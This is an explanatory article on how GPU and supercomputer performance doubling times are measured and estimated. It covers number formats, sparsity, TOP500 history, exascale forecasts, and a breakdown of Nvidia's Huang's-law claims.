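# GPU and supercomputer performance: measured doubling times and how well they have held

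## What a doubling time measures and how it is estimated

A doubling time is how long a class of computers takes to become twice as fast, assuming that speed grows by the same percentage every year. Engineers have described progress in computing this way since the 1960s, and now do the same for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for AI computation, and for the supercomputers that companies and governments build from them. Published doubling times for GPUs range from under one year to more than four, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers chose to count.

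People who forecast AI rely on these rates because better models have so far needed more computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and calls this growth a major driver of progress in language models and image generation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, attributes part of the growth to leading chips, whose performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Anyone estimating how large a model a company could train in 2035 therefore needs a hardware growth rate, and differences in that rate compound. Over ten years, growth of 36% a year multiplies speed by about 22, while growth of 62% a year multiplies it by about 124.

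### Operations and number formats

Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of these per second, a petaFLOP/s a thousand trillion, and an exaFLOP/s a million trillion. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in a single step, which counts as two operations.

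GPUs were first built to draw computer graphics, which means repeating the same simple calculation for many pixels. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, and that work can be split among parallel units just as well.

A GPU's speed depends heavily on the number format it uses, which sets how many bits store each value. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and so on down to FP4. Shorter formats store values less precisely, but they need less memory and circuitry, so a chip of a given size can process more values each second. Scientific simulations often need FP64. AI training mostly used 32-bit formats until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and has since been moving to 8.

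Tensor cores, which Nvidia, the dominant GPU maker, has built into its chips since 2017, widened the gap between formats. A general-purpose core works on individual numbers, while a tensor core works on small matrices. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

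The specifications that Nvidia publishes for Rubin, its current GPU, give an idea of the range:

| Format on one Rubin GPU | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 |
| FP32 | 130 |
| TF32 (tensor cores) | 2,000 |
| FP16 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 17,500 |
| FP4, dense | 35,000 |
| FP4, sparse | 50,000 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same chip but differ by a factor of about 1,500. Even "32-bit speed" is ambiguous, because it can include TF32, a tensor-core format that Nvidia offers as a substitute for FP32 but that keeps only 19 bits of each value. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as 32-bit performance, which would make Rubin's figure 15 times higher than the FP32 row.

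The last row involves sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros. It works only if at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, and it doubles the advertised speed on most chips, though Rubin's FP4 gain is smaller. Dense speed is the speed without sparsity. Vendors often print the sparse figure in large type, so researchers have to correct for it. For example, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides Nvidia's 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs by 72, then halves the result to remove sparsity, which gives 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU in 16-bit formats.

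Total Processing Performance (TPP) offers a way to compare chips across number formats. It multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. US export rules use it, counting only dense speed. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, reaches about 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and about 2,000 at 8 bits, so its TPP is roughly 16,000 in both formats. TPP therefore removes the gain that comes only from using shorter numbers. Rubin's TPP still differs by format, at 64,000 for 16 bits and 140,000 for 8 bits, because Nvidia made the chip more than twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The export rules use the highest value.

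### Peak speed and achieved speed

All of these are peak figures. Manufacturers calculate them by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock tick and by the clock frequency. The frequency is usually the "boost" setting, which Del Sozzo and colleagues point out a chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats and slows down. Real programs also fall short of the peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips.

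AI developers track the shortfall as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations needed per token}}{\text{peak operations per second}}$$

where a token is a fragment of text, typically a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on the newer B300, and 18% after counting the slow periods that follow restarts. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites a range of 20–70% for AI training and only 5–20% for common supercomputing work.

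A doubling time depends only on ratios, so if programs always reached the same share of peak speed, say 40%, achieved speed would double exactly as often as peak speed. The two doubling times differ when that share changes. Between the H100 and the B300, peak 16-bit speed rose about 2.3-fold, but the utilization figures for Llama and Beam imply that achieved speed per chip rose by only 11–26%. Different teams trained those two models with different software, so the comparison is a poor measure of the chips, but it gives a sense of how much more peak speed can rise than achieved speed.

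Researchers mostly use peak speed anyway, because it is available for every chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues study GPUs from 2007 to 2025, for example, and no single benchmark covers them all. The main exception is the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which ranks machines by their measured speed on a test called Linpack.

### Chips, dollars and whole systems

"Compute growth" can mean growth in the speed of one chip, the speed a dollar buys, or the speed of an entire installation. A Rubin GPU has a peak of 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits. A rack of 72 has 288 petaFLOP/s, and the 40,000-GPU site that Nvidia describes has 160 exaFLOP/s. Going from the chip to the site takes money, floor space and electricity but no improvement in the chip, so the speed of whole systems can grow much faster than the speed of chips. In the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, the number of chips and the speed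 of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so total speed grew roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Speed per dollar usually grows more slowly than speed per chip, because the best chips keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with the GB300 of 2025. The GB300 has about 200 times the total processing performance (TPP) and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over those nine years, speed doubled every 14 months on average, and speed per dollar every 21 months.

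The meaning of "one chip" has also changed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, joins two pieces of silicon and presents them to software as a single GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the pair as one, so some of the growth they measure comes from putting more silicon in the package.

### Fitting the curve

To estimate a growth rate, researchers plot each machine's performance against its release date and fit an exponential curve:

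$$Y = a\,e^{bt}$$

Here $Y$ is performance, $t$ is time in years, $a$ is the fitted performance at the start, and $b$ sets the pace. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\ln Y = \ln a + bt$$

Ordinary linear regression then finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Taking the logarithm turns equal ratios into equal distances, so a step from 1 to 2 TFLOP/s counts as much as a step from 1,000 to 2,000, and the newest machines don't dominate the fit.

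Performance grows by a factor of $e^b$ in one year, so the annual growth rate is $e^b - 1$. The doubling time $T$ satisfies $e^{bT} = 2$, so $T = \ln 2 / b$, where $\ln 2$ is about 0.693. Three of the rates below come from the studies already introduced. Epoch AI found 36% for 16-bit chip speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, and Pilz and colleagues found 2.5-fold growth for leading AI supercomputers.

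| Annual growth | $b$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.307 | 2.3 years |
| 41% | 0.347 | 2 years |
| 62% | 0.482 | 1.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (150%) | 0.916 | 9 months |

The 41% row is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. The law describes the number of transistors and does not directly describe speed, but for decades the two rose together because of Dennard scaling. This rule, set out in 1974 by the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues, holds that as transistors shrink, the power each one needs falls in proportion to its area. Manufacturers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. From the mid-2000s, transistors kept shrinking but their power use no longer fell in proportion,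 and designers turned to parallel and specialised units for more speed. Some of the progress in GPUs has come from higher power use. The fastest Nvidia datacenter GPU of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and its 2025 counterpart is rated at 1,100 watts.

### What a confidence interval covers

Studies usually report a 90% confidence interval for the growth rate. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples of machines from the same underlying trend and computed an interval from each, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate their interval from the scatter of the points around the fitted line. Epoch AI uses bootstrapping in its 2023 study. It draws machines at random from its dataset, with repeats allowed, and refits the line. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting growth rates.

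Both methods measure how much the estimate depends on which machines happened to fall near or far from the line. Neither can detect that the dataset is missing a certain kind of machine, or that a straight line was the wrong shape. Pilz and colleagues report 2.5-fold growth with a narrow interval of 2.4 to 2.7, but they fitted it to 57 systems from a dataset that they estimate holds 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If secretive owners expanded faster or slower than open ones, the true rate could lie well outside the interval. Closely related machines also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. For example, the 102 GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues include more than a dozen models from a single Nvidia generation.

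### Choices that move the answer

Before fitting a trend, a researcher has to decide which machines to include. Including every model measures the average of what manufacturers offered, while including only the fastest of each year measures the frontier. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' analysis, restricting the data to the fastest models raises growth in 16-bit performance from 62% to 69% a year. Researchers can also weight each chip by how much buyers spent on it, as Epoch AI does for performance per dollar, so that chips with few sales count for little. Including gaming cards and little-used accelerators pulls the fitted line away from the trend for the chips that dominate AI work.

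The number format can affect the doubling time more. Within the same family of Nvidia GPUs, doubling times range from 1.4 years at 16 bits to 3.8 years at 64 bits on models with few FP64 units, because Nvidia has been devoting more chip area to AI and less to high-precision arithmetic. Counting sparse speed shortens the 16-bit figure to 1.27 years.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the start date. Pilz and colleagues begin their regression in 2019, which leaves out several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that sit well above the later trend. A line that began with those systems would start higher and climb less steeply. They excluded them because their earlier data were too thin, which is reasonable, but it means the nine-month doubling time applies specifically to 2019–2025.

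The hardest choice is how to treat a one-off jump. Suppose a manufacturer releases one chip a year from year 0 to year 10, each 25% faster than the last, which is a doubling time of 3.1 years. In year 5 it also adds a new kind of arithmetic unit that makes that chip and all later ones ten times faster. Regression on the eleven chips gives growth of 71% a year and a doubling time of 1.3 years. The line appears to fit well, accounting for 90% of the variation in log speed, but its 90% confidence interval of 53% to 91% a year is far above the 25% improvement seen in every year but one. Extending the line five more years predicts a 15-fold gain, whereas the gain will be about threefold if chips keep improving by 25% a year without another new unit.

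Tensor cores and shorter number formats were jumps of this kind, and researchers have handled them differently. Epoch AI's 2023 study reported a 2.3-year doubling time for FP32 and, separately, a roughly tenfold gain from switching to 16-bit tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend line to everything. They argue that tensor cores and older units compete for the same area of silicon, so separating them misses the trade-off Nvidia made. They also use 32-bit speed as the 16-bit figure for chips before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so their 62% figure includes the gains from both 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. The single line fairly describes what buyers got, but using it as a forecast assumes that gains of similar size will keep arriving about as often.

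Performance per dollar can also grow in jumps, so an average rate may not match the growth in any part of the period it covers. Epoch AI finds that the performance an average dollar bought grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, but the annual rate was 6% until mid-2024 and then close to 100% as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

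## The TOP500 list and two decades of fast growth, 1993 to 2013

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers by measured speed twice a year since June 1993, using the same test throughout. Over its first twenty years, the speed of the top machine rose about 570,000-fold, equivalent to doubling every 12.6 months.

The TOP500 list replaced a yearly count of how many supercomputers each manufacturer had installed, which Hans Meuer, a professor at the University of Mannheim, presented from 1986 to 1992. At that time "supercomputer" meant a vector computer, a machine that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and the 1992 count came to 530. By then companies were also selling massively parallel machines, which link hundreds of microprocessors, so a count of vector computers no longer described the market. Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier dropped the fixed definition and ranked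 machines by speed instead. They chose to list 500 machines because they knew of several hundred vector supercomputers and doubted that there were a thousand, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Strohmaier expected to make the list only once, but the two men recalculated it in November 1993 to see how much had changed, and the project has continued since.

### What Linpack runs

Linpack solves a system of $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. The system is dense, meaning that nearly every unknown appears in nearly every equation. The rules require a standard method, LU factorisation with partial pivoting, which combines equations to eliminate one unknown after another and reorders them to limit rounding errors. It takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations, all in FP64. Nobody counts the operations as the machine runs. The score comes from the formula and the running time $t$:

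$$R \approx \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\,n^3}{t}$$

The first No. 1 was the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, built by the company Thinking Machines. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists a problem size of 52,224 equations, which take about 95 trillion operations to solve. At the machine's score of 59.7 gigaFLOP/s (billion operations per second), the run would have taken about 27 minutes. By 2012 the largest runs took more than 20 hours, according to Meuer and Gietl's *Supercomputers*.

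Because the formula fixes the number of operations, the rules forbid methods that would get full credit for less work. These include Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer steps, and programs that compute a rough answer at low precision and then refine it. Growth on the list therefore comes from hardware and from better tuning of the same algorithm.

Owners may choose the number of equations, $n$, and large problems keep the processors busier. The CM-5 reached only half its best speed with 24,064 equations. The list ranks machines by their best Linpack speed, Rmax, and also gives their theoretical peak, Rpeak. The CM-5's Rmax was 46% of its Rpeak of 131 gigaFLOP/s. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese climate-modelling machine that led the list from 2002 to 2004, achieved 88% of its peak.

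Most scientific programs run more slowly than Linpack, which puts little strain on memory. To check whether this distorts the trend, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, compared each year's No. 1 machine with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance scientific programs. From 1993 to 2014 the winning programs averaged half the Linpack speed of the No. 1 machine, but their speed grew almost as fast, by 85% a year against 89%. Prize winners are exceptional, and Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, put realistic programs at 5–10% of peak. Still, the similar growth rates make it unlikely that the trend was limited to Linpack.

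### How machines enter the list

Owners and manufacturers submit their own results to the TOP500. The editors reserve the right to verify a score, and the list's *Introduction and Objectives* also bars machines built mainly to rank highly. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in practice almost nobody checks the scores independently.

Owners can also keep their machines off the list, as the University of Illinois did with Blue Waters (ffoulkes, 2015, *Benchmarks Schmenchmarks Big Iron Data and the November 2015 TOP500*). In the 1990s the list also undercounted clusters that research groups built from ordinary workstations, because no manufacturer submitted results for them. Benhari and colleagues consider the early lists fairly exhaustive and say the more serious gaps, including most of the largest cloud companies' machines, arose in roughly the decade before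 2024. Missing machines are therefore a smaller problem for the 1993–2013 trend than for later ones.

### How fast the list grew

The 2013 figures below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). The No. 1 that June was Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology.

| | June 1993 | June 2013 | Increase | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | 33.86 petaFLOP/s | 567,000-fold | 94% | 12.6 months |
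| No. 500 | 0.422 gigaFLOP/s | 96.6 TFLOP/s | 229,000-fold | 85% | 13.5 months |
| Sum of all 500 | 1.17 TFLOP/s | 223 petaFLOP/s | 191,000-fold | 84% | 13.7 months |

These rates use only the first and last lists, which is risky for the No. 1 position because one purchase can double the record, and that record may then stand for years. Five months after the first list, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel raised the top score to about 124 gigaFLOP/s, and starting from that machine lengthens the doubling time to 13.0 months. The Earth Simulator has a larger effect. The top speed doubled every 11.7 months from the CM-5 to the Earth Simulator's debut in June 2002, but two years later the same machine was still No. 1 and the average doubling time since 1993 had lengthened to 14.3 months.

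The speed of the 500th system rises more smoothly than that of the top system because it depends on hundreds of buyers, while the top position can depend on a single government's budget. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems dropped off the list every six months as other owners installed faster ones. The speed needed to stay on the list therefore tracks the market for mid-sized machines.

The sum is also sensitive to a few large machines. TOP500 (2013) reported that the top 17 systems supplied half of it in November 2013. The No. 1 machine's share rose from 5% in June 1993 to 15% in June 2013, so its speed grew three times as much as the sum.

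By the end of the period, the performance gap between the top and bottom of the list was widening. TOP500 (2014) put the 500th system's performance growth at 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that. Strohmaier and colleagues attributed the slowdown mainly to buyers, who had almost stopped increasing the number of processors per machine. A few very large installations kept the slowdown from fully showing in the combined performance of all 500 systems until June 2013, after which growth in that total slowed too.

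Writers often quote a doubling time of 14 months for the No. 1 machine, or growth of 81% a year, which fits the early record. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (1999), in *The marketplace of high-performance computing*, found growth of about 80% a year both at the top of the list and in its total performance. Meuer and Gietl fitted exponential curves to data up to June 2012 and got doubling times of 13.2 months for the No. 1 system and 13 months for the 500th. The difference of about a month matters over a long period. Doubling every 14 months for twenty years gives a 145,000-fold increase, about a quarter of the increase recorded at No. 1. The 14-month figure is nearly right for the list's total performance.

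### Why supercomputers outpaced Moore's law

Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, implies about a 1,000-fold increase in twenty years. The TOP500's editors compared their list with a faster version, a doubling every 18 months, which implies about a 10,000-fold increase. The top machine's speed grew at least 55 times more than either version predicts.

Comparing the CM-5 with Tianhe-2 shows roughly where the gain came from. The CM-5 had 1,024 processors, averaging 58 million floating-point operations per second on Linpack. Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes, each with two ordinary Intel processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators, for a total of 80,000 chips averaging 423 billion. The number of processors rose 78-fold and their average speed about 7,300-fold. The total gain was 19.1 doublings, 6.3 from more processors and 12.8 from faster ones.

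The figure of 1,024 processors for the CM-5 leaves out the four vector coprocessors that each one had, while the figure for Tianhe-2 includes its accelerators. This makes the CM-5's speed per unit look higher by comparison. If the coprocessors count too, the number of units rose only 16-fold and the speed of each rose about 36,000-fold. Faster processors then account for roughly four-fifths of the doublings instead of two-thirds.

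Two machines may not represent the whole list. Strohmaier and colleagues examined the list's new systems, excluding those with vector processors or accelerators. Up to 2008, the number of processors per system grew by 29% a year and the speed of each processor by 45%. Together these give growth of 87% a year, about two-fifths of it from the number of processors. Processor speed grew at a rate between the two versions of Moore's law, so most of the list's lead over Moore's law came from building larger machines.

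Processor clock speeds rose until Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s and then levelled off at about 3 gigahertz, so manufacturers began putting several cores on each chip. The speed of a single core stagnated in the late 2000s, but the speed of a whole chip kept growing by 45% a year.

Machines grew partly because their parts got cheaper. In the early 1990s builders switched from custom-made processors to microprocessors already mass-produced for workstations, so the same budget bought more processors. Governments also paid for very large installations. The US programme ASCI, which simulated nuclear weapons to keep the existing stockpile reliable, set out to buy the largest parallel computers technically possible for three national laboratories. In 1997 its ASCI Red, with more than 9,000 processors, became the first machine to exceed 1 TFLOP/s on Linpack. Electricity use rose as these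 projects expanded. ASCI Red drew about 0.8 megawatts, and Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts while running Linpack.

Accelerators added to the growth near the end of this period, mostly at the top of the list. Accelerators are GPUs or similar chips that do the heavy arithmetic in place of a machine's ordinary processors. Only 54 of the 500 systems used them in June 2013, but four of those were in the top ten and supplied more than a quarter of the whole list's performance.

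### Forecasts and the first target dates for exascale

For about a decade, forecasters did well by extending the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In 1999 Strohmaier and colleagues predicted a 100 TFLOP/s machine by 2005 and a petaFLOP/s machine around 2009. IBM's BlueGene/L had reached 281 TFLOP/s by November 2005, and its Roadrunner passed a petaFLOP/s in 2008. The fitted line was more accurate than ASCI's own plans, which had called for 100 TFLOP/s by April 2003. The fastest machine on the list at the end of 2003 was still the Earth Simulator, at 36 TFLOP/s.

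The milestones also came eleven years apart. The Cray-2 passed one gigaFLOP/s in 1986, ASCI Red one teraFLOP/s in 1997 and Roadrunner one petaFLOP/s in 2008. The same interval would put the first exaFLOP/s machine in 2019, the date Meuer and Gietl gave in 2012. They had "no doubt" that it would arrive within the decade, though they thought physical limits might prevent the next thousandfold increase.

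Government planners had hoped for earlier dates. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked what technology it would take to build an exaflop machine by 2015. A workshop in December 2009, described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, aimed for 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* (2010) used the same target year and limited the machine's cost to $200 million and its power to 20 megawatts.

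The power limit was the main difficulty, because an exaflop machine running on 20 megawatts can use only 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each operation. Peter Kogge, who led the panel that DARPA commissioned, reported that arithmetic circuits alone were using about 70. Engineers could expect to cut that to between 5 and 10 within a decade, but moving numbers between memory and processors takes far more energy than the arithmetic. The panel expected conventional designs to use a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015. Its own new design still needed 67 megawatts under favourable assumptions about memory use, and a later study put the real figure closer to 500. Kogge concluded that 2015 was out of reach and that an exaflop machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

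Horst Simon, one of the TOP500's editors, argued against extending the trend line. He had bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $1,000 that no exaflop machine would exist by 2019, and the two later doubled the stake, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. In the TOP500 interview *No Exascale for You!* (2013), Simon argued that recent gains in energy efficiency were a one-off result of the switch to accelerators and simpler cores around 2010. He also expected a single Linpack run on an exaflop machine to take five or six days.

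Simon somewhat overstated the power problem. He said the most efficient machines needed one to two megawatts per petaFLOP/s, but Titan, the American machine that was No. 1 when he spoke, needed less than half a megawatt per petaFLOP/s. Even at Titan's efficiency, an exaflop machine would have drawn about 470 megawatts, more than twenty times the planners' limit.

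## The first GPU estimates and Huang's law

Su and colleagues (2017) found that the speed of GPUs had doubled every 2.4 years, a little slower than Moore's law. A year later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described a pace more than twice as fast, and by 2024 his figures implied a doubling every 0.8 years. Most of that gap exists because they counted different kinds of operations, and some of it because they compared different chips.

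### From graphics to general computing

Until 2006, Nvidia's GPUs had separate units for separate steps of drawing a picture. Vertex shaders worked out where the corners of each shape fell on the screen, and pixel shaders worked out the colours. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, that year's Tesla design replaced them with a single kind of core and grouped the cores into blocks that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. In 2007 Nvidia added CUDA, a framework for writing non-graphics programs, and in 2008 it added hardware for FP64.

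Measurements of the trend start at about the same time. In a 2022 study of GPU prices, Epoch AI excluded every card from before 2006, partly because it could find a speed in FLOP/s for only one of the 15 it had. It also doubted that chips built only for graphics were comparable with later ones.

GPUs need their own trend line because they use energy differently from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. Unlike a GPU, a CPU predicts which instruction comes next, starts on it, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a Singapore talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), that fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 100 times as much energy on a CPU. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) estimates that ordinary CPU upgrades raise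 throughput four- to fivefold in eight years, a doubling every 3.4 to 4 years.

### The first doubling times

The 2.4-year doubling time from Su and colleagues covers 2006 to 2017. It corresponds to growth of 33% a year, or about 24-fold over the period.

Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, collected specifications for more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs. They attributed the continuing rise in GPU speed to higher clock frequencies, larger chips and higher power limits. Their best-known result is that GPU speed per watt doubled only every three to four years. Compared with the 2.4-year doubling time for speed, this suggests that efficiency gains accounted for 60–80% of the doublings and higher power use for the rest. The split is rough because the two studies used different data.

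Sun and colleagues also found that CPUs were catching up with GPUs, nearly the opposite of what Huang was saying at the time. GPUs were still faster throughout, but the ratio of GPU to CPU performance was shrinking because CPU makers had added cores and instructions that process several numbers at once.

Later data support the slower estimate. Epoch AI combined the GPU records from Sun and colleagues with another collection, covering 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, and found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.31 years (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.51). For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.0 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from laboratories spending more on better GPUs over time, which would make the doubling time look shorter even if the chips improved no faster.

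All of Epoch AI's figures here are for 32-bit arithmetic. They describe general-purpose computing well, but they exclude the tensor cores and shorter number formats that AI came to depend on.

### How Huang's law took shape

Huang made the first version of the claim in March 2018, at Nvidia's annual conference. He said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular dynamics simulations, which track the movement of atoms, 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law would have given a tenfold speedup. The tenfold figure assumes the faster version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years would have given less than a sixfold speedup.

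Perry named the claim that spring in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*. According to her, Huang wanted to count advances in interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as in circuits. By that definition, the law covers much more than chip speed, since a better algorithm can speed up a simulation on the same hardware.

AI soon replaced molecular dynamics as the measure. The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* traces the change to a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column by Christopher Mims. Using Dally's data, Mims reported that Nvidia's chips had become 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020. He cautiously defined the law as performance more than doubling every two years, although performance in his data more than doubled every year. Nvidia adopted the stronger wording, annual doubling, in December 2020. Shine's *Nvidia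 predicts doubling of AI performance* quotes Dally as expecting annual doubling to continue "for the foreseeable future".

Nvidia has since extended the comparison three times:

| Year of claim | Gain | Period | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25-fold, molecular dynamics | 5 years | 1.08 years |
| 2020 | 317-fold, AI calculations | 7.5 years | 0.90 years |
| 2023 | 1,000-fold, AI inference | 10 years | 1.00 years |
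| 2024 | 1,000-fold, "AI compute" | 8 years | 0.80 years |
| 2026 | 5,000-fold, GPU performance | 12 years | 0.98 years |

Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.

Dally's slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) contain the data behind the 2023 version, which cover seven chips, each at its fastest format for AI. The K20X of 2012 has 3.94 TFLOP/s in a 32-bit format, the P100 of 2016 has 21.2 in a 16-bit format, and the H100 has 4,000 in an 8-bit format with sparsity.

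On that chart, speed rises tenfold between the V100 of 2017 and the A100 of 2020, from 125 to 1,248 trillion operations per second, partly because the chart mixes number formats and counts sparsity. Dally's 2021 slides for the conference MLSys list the A100's dense 16-bit speed as 312 trillion, which is 2.5 times the V100's. Moving to 8-bit integers doubles the A100's figure, and sparsity doubles it again.

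The average doubling time also depends on the starting chip. The 2024 and 2026 versions both end with Blackwell at about 20,000 TFLOP/s, but the 2024 version starts with the P100 and the 2026 version with the K20X. Speed rose only about fivefold from the K20X to the P100, doubling roughly every year and a half. Starting with the P100 in 2016 leaves out those slower years and cuts the average doubling time from 0.98 years to 0.80.

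### Taking the thousandfold gain apart

At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Huang said that AI compute had grown 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on Pascal, the P100's generation, to 20,000 on Blackwell, according to IoT World Today. Del Sozzo and colleagues identify the Blackwell chip as the B200 and its figure as FP4 with sparsity. The P100 figure is for FP16, and that chip had no sparsity feature.

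Blackwell's rated speed doubles when precision drops from 16 bits to 8, doubles again from 8 bits to 4, and doubles once more with sparsity. Dividing the rated 20,000 TFLOP/s by eight gives a dense 16-bit speed of 2,500 TFLOP/s, about 130 times the P100's. The full gain is therefore roughly 130 × 4 × 2, where the 4 comes from lower precision and the 2 from sparsity.

| What counts | Blackwell (TFLOP/s) | Gain over P100 | Doubling time |
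|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter formats and sparsity | 20,000 | 1,053-fold | 0.80 years |
| Shorter formats only | 10,000 | 526-fold | 0.89 years |
| Sparsity only | 5,000 | 263-fold | 1.00 years |
| Neither | 2,500 | 132-fold | 1.14 years |

The Next Platform made a similar correction in 2024 and arrived at a 263-fold gain, but it adjusted only for the change in number format, not for sparsity.

Nvidia's specifications vary slightly. Dally's chart gives the P100 21.2 TFLOP/s rather than 19. The 2,500 figure matches the rating of the GB200, a version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells with its own CPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues exclude such combined products, and the highest dense 16-bit speed among their GPUs is 2,250. Using 21.2 and 2,250 gives a 106-fold gain and a doubling time of 1.19 years, so the choice of specification matters much less than the choice of number format.

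Even the 132-fold gain includes two large one-off changes. The first is the tensor core, which arrived a year after the P100 and raised 16-bit speed about sixfold in one generation, mainly by cutting overhead. Dally estimates that a GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting its inputs. In the older design, each instruction did one multiplication and one addition, which took only 1.5 picojoules. A tensor-core instruction does 128 operations, which take about 110 picojoules, so most of the energy goes into arithmetic.

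The second change is that Blackwell combines two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Dally said in his *NUS120* talk that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting them as one GPU. Per piece of silicon, dense 16-bit performance is 66 times that of the P100, a doubling every 1.3 years.

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports estimates by Nvidia's Dally of what produced the 1,000-fold gain up to 2023: 16-fold from number formats, 12.5-fold from more complex instructions, 2.5-fold from better manufacturing and twofold from sparsity. Of the roughly 10 doublings in that gain, number formats account for 4, instructions for 3.6, manufacturing for 1.3 and sparsity for 1.

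These shares depend partly on how the gains are counted. The move from 32 bits to 8 shortens each number fourfold, and a separate article in The Next Platform attributes a fourfold gain to precision and a hundredfold gain to architecture. Dally attributes a 16-fold gain to number formats because circuits multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Halving the length of both numbers therefore cuts the energy to about a quarter. By his method, the move from 16 bits to 4 would account for more than the factor of four in the 2024 comparison.

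To explain the 5,000-fold gain up to 2024, Dally raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to three, and added a factor of two for the second piece of silicon. Almost all of the extra fivefold gain since the H100 therefore came from FP4 and from doubling the silicon.

### Whether shorter formats should count

Nvidia argues that gains from lower-precision arithmetic should count because customers use it. A company that runs a language model wants acceptable answers at the lowest cost, and has no reason to keep 16-bit arithmetic if 4-bit arithmetic provides them. The Next Platform accepts this argument and says the move to FP4 need not substantially hurt language models.

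FP4 did take engineering to make usable. In the separate Next Platform article, Dally warned that simply going from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously". Four bits can encode only 16 values. If a chip spaces them widely enough to cover the largest number in a neural network layer, few are left for the small numbers that make up most of the layer.

Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale, so the available values fit that group more closely. Its engineers also cut off extreme values, which makes the errors larger on a few numbers but smaller on the rest. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Each group's scale takes another 8 bits, so each number occupies 4.5 bits on average.

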